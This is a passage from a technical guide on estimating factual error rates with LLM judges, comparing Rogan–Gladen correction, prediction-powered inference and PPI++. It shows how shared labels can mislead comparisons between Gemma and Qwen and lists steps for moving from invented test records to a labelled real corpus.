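Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary method, and setting λ = 0 leaves the checker out. The evaluator picks the λ that minimises the variance, about 0.56 in this example.

| Method | Estimated error rate | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
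| Human labels alone | 25.0% | 3.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with *s* and *c* from the 500 labels | 23.1% | 5.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 24.0% | 3.6 |
| PPI++ | 24.4% | 3.2 |

In this example the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the checker, because dividing by *s* + *c* − 1, which is 0.52 here, nearly doubles any sampling error in the numerator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Its gain over human labels alone is modest here because the checker catches only 60 per cent of errors. With PPI++, the 500 labels give about the same precision as 705 labels without the checker. If the checker caught 90 per cent of errors, the margin for the ordinary method would fall to about 2.7 points.

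The labelled claims must come from the corpus whose error rate the evaluator wants to know. If the evaluator used the rehearsal instead, where half of the claims were wrong, the checker would have missed 10 errors and raised 8 false alarms among 200 claims. The correction would be 0.01 and the estimate 21 per cent, but the true rate would be 14.6 per cent if *s* and *c* were 0.90 and 0.92. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this problem because it requires only *s* and *c*, not the share of errors, to be the same in both sets. It is the better choice when the labelled set has a different mix of right and wrong claims but the same kinds of error.

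Both methods also treat the human labels as correct. If annotators catch 90 per cent of wrong claims and reject 2 per cent of correct ones, a true error rate of 5 per cent will appear as 6.4 per cent, however many claims they label.

### Comparing two models

Labelling one model's claims and reusing its *s* and *c* for other models saves money, but it can make the worse model look better. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) showed this with biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, and Mistral Large judged both models' answers.

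Fiedler summarises a judge's performance by *J* = *s* + *c* − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The table shows the result each method gave for Gemma's 4.8-point lead.

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
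| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Correcting with shared labels made the raw result considerably worse, and the corrected interval would have convinced most readers that Qwen was better. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its interval excluded the true value. The judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers (*J* = 0.09), so its verdicts were of little use to any method.

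This is an extreme case, but a moderate judge can also give misleading results. On mathematics questions, *J* was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero, so sharing labels between the models seemed reasonable. The models were practically tied, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Free-text checkers can also treat models differently, as GPT-5.4 did under the strict faithfulness instructions described earlier.

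Fiedler recommends that a report on judged results state whether the figures are raw or corrected, by which method, and whether the models shared labels. It should also give *s*, *c* and *J* with their intervals, and the difference in *J* between models. If *J* is low or differs between the models, the evaluator should make a weaker claim instead of looking for the method with the most favourable result.

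### From invented records to a real corpus

An evaluator can use invented records to prepare for real data, provided that each move to more realistic material comes with new measurements. A reasonable order of work is:

1. Rehearse the checker on documents about people like Marant, with planted errors and clean text. Repair any step that fails, and record *s* and *c*.
2. Have the models summarise the invented documents, and have people read a random sample of the summaries in full, using the records. Measure *s* and *c* again, now on natural errors and the models' own wording.
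3. Try the guidelines on 50 to 100 claims from the real corpus. At least two people should label each claim independently and write down their reasons. Measure their agreement, and rewrite the guidelines where they disagree. If the checker searches for its evidence, measure retrieval recall again as well.
4. Draw about 500 claims at random from each model's output on the real corpus. Annotators should label them without seeing the checker's verdicts. Use these labels to replace the values of *s*, *c* and *J* from the invented documents.
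5. Run the checker on the remaining claims and combine its flags with the labels by PPI++. Publish the raw flag rate, the corrected rate with its interval, the number of labels and the guidelines. If λ is close to zero, the checker is adding almost nothing, and the money is better spent on more labels.

Later changes to the evaluation require different amounts of human labelling. A new checker needs no new labels, since the evaluator can run it on the claims already labelled. A new model needs its own labelled sample, even on the same documents, and so does a new corpus. If the guidelines change, people have to recheck the old claims, because a true but unsupported detail that passed under the old rules may fail under the new ones.
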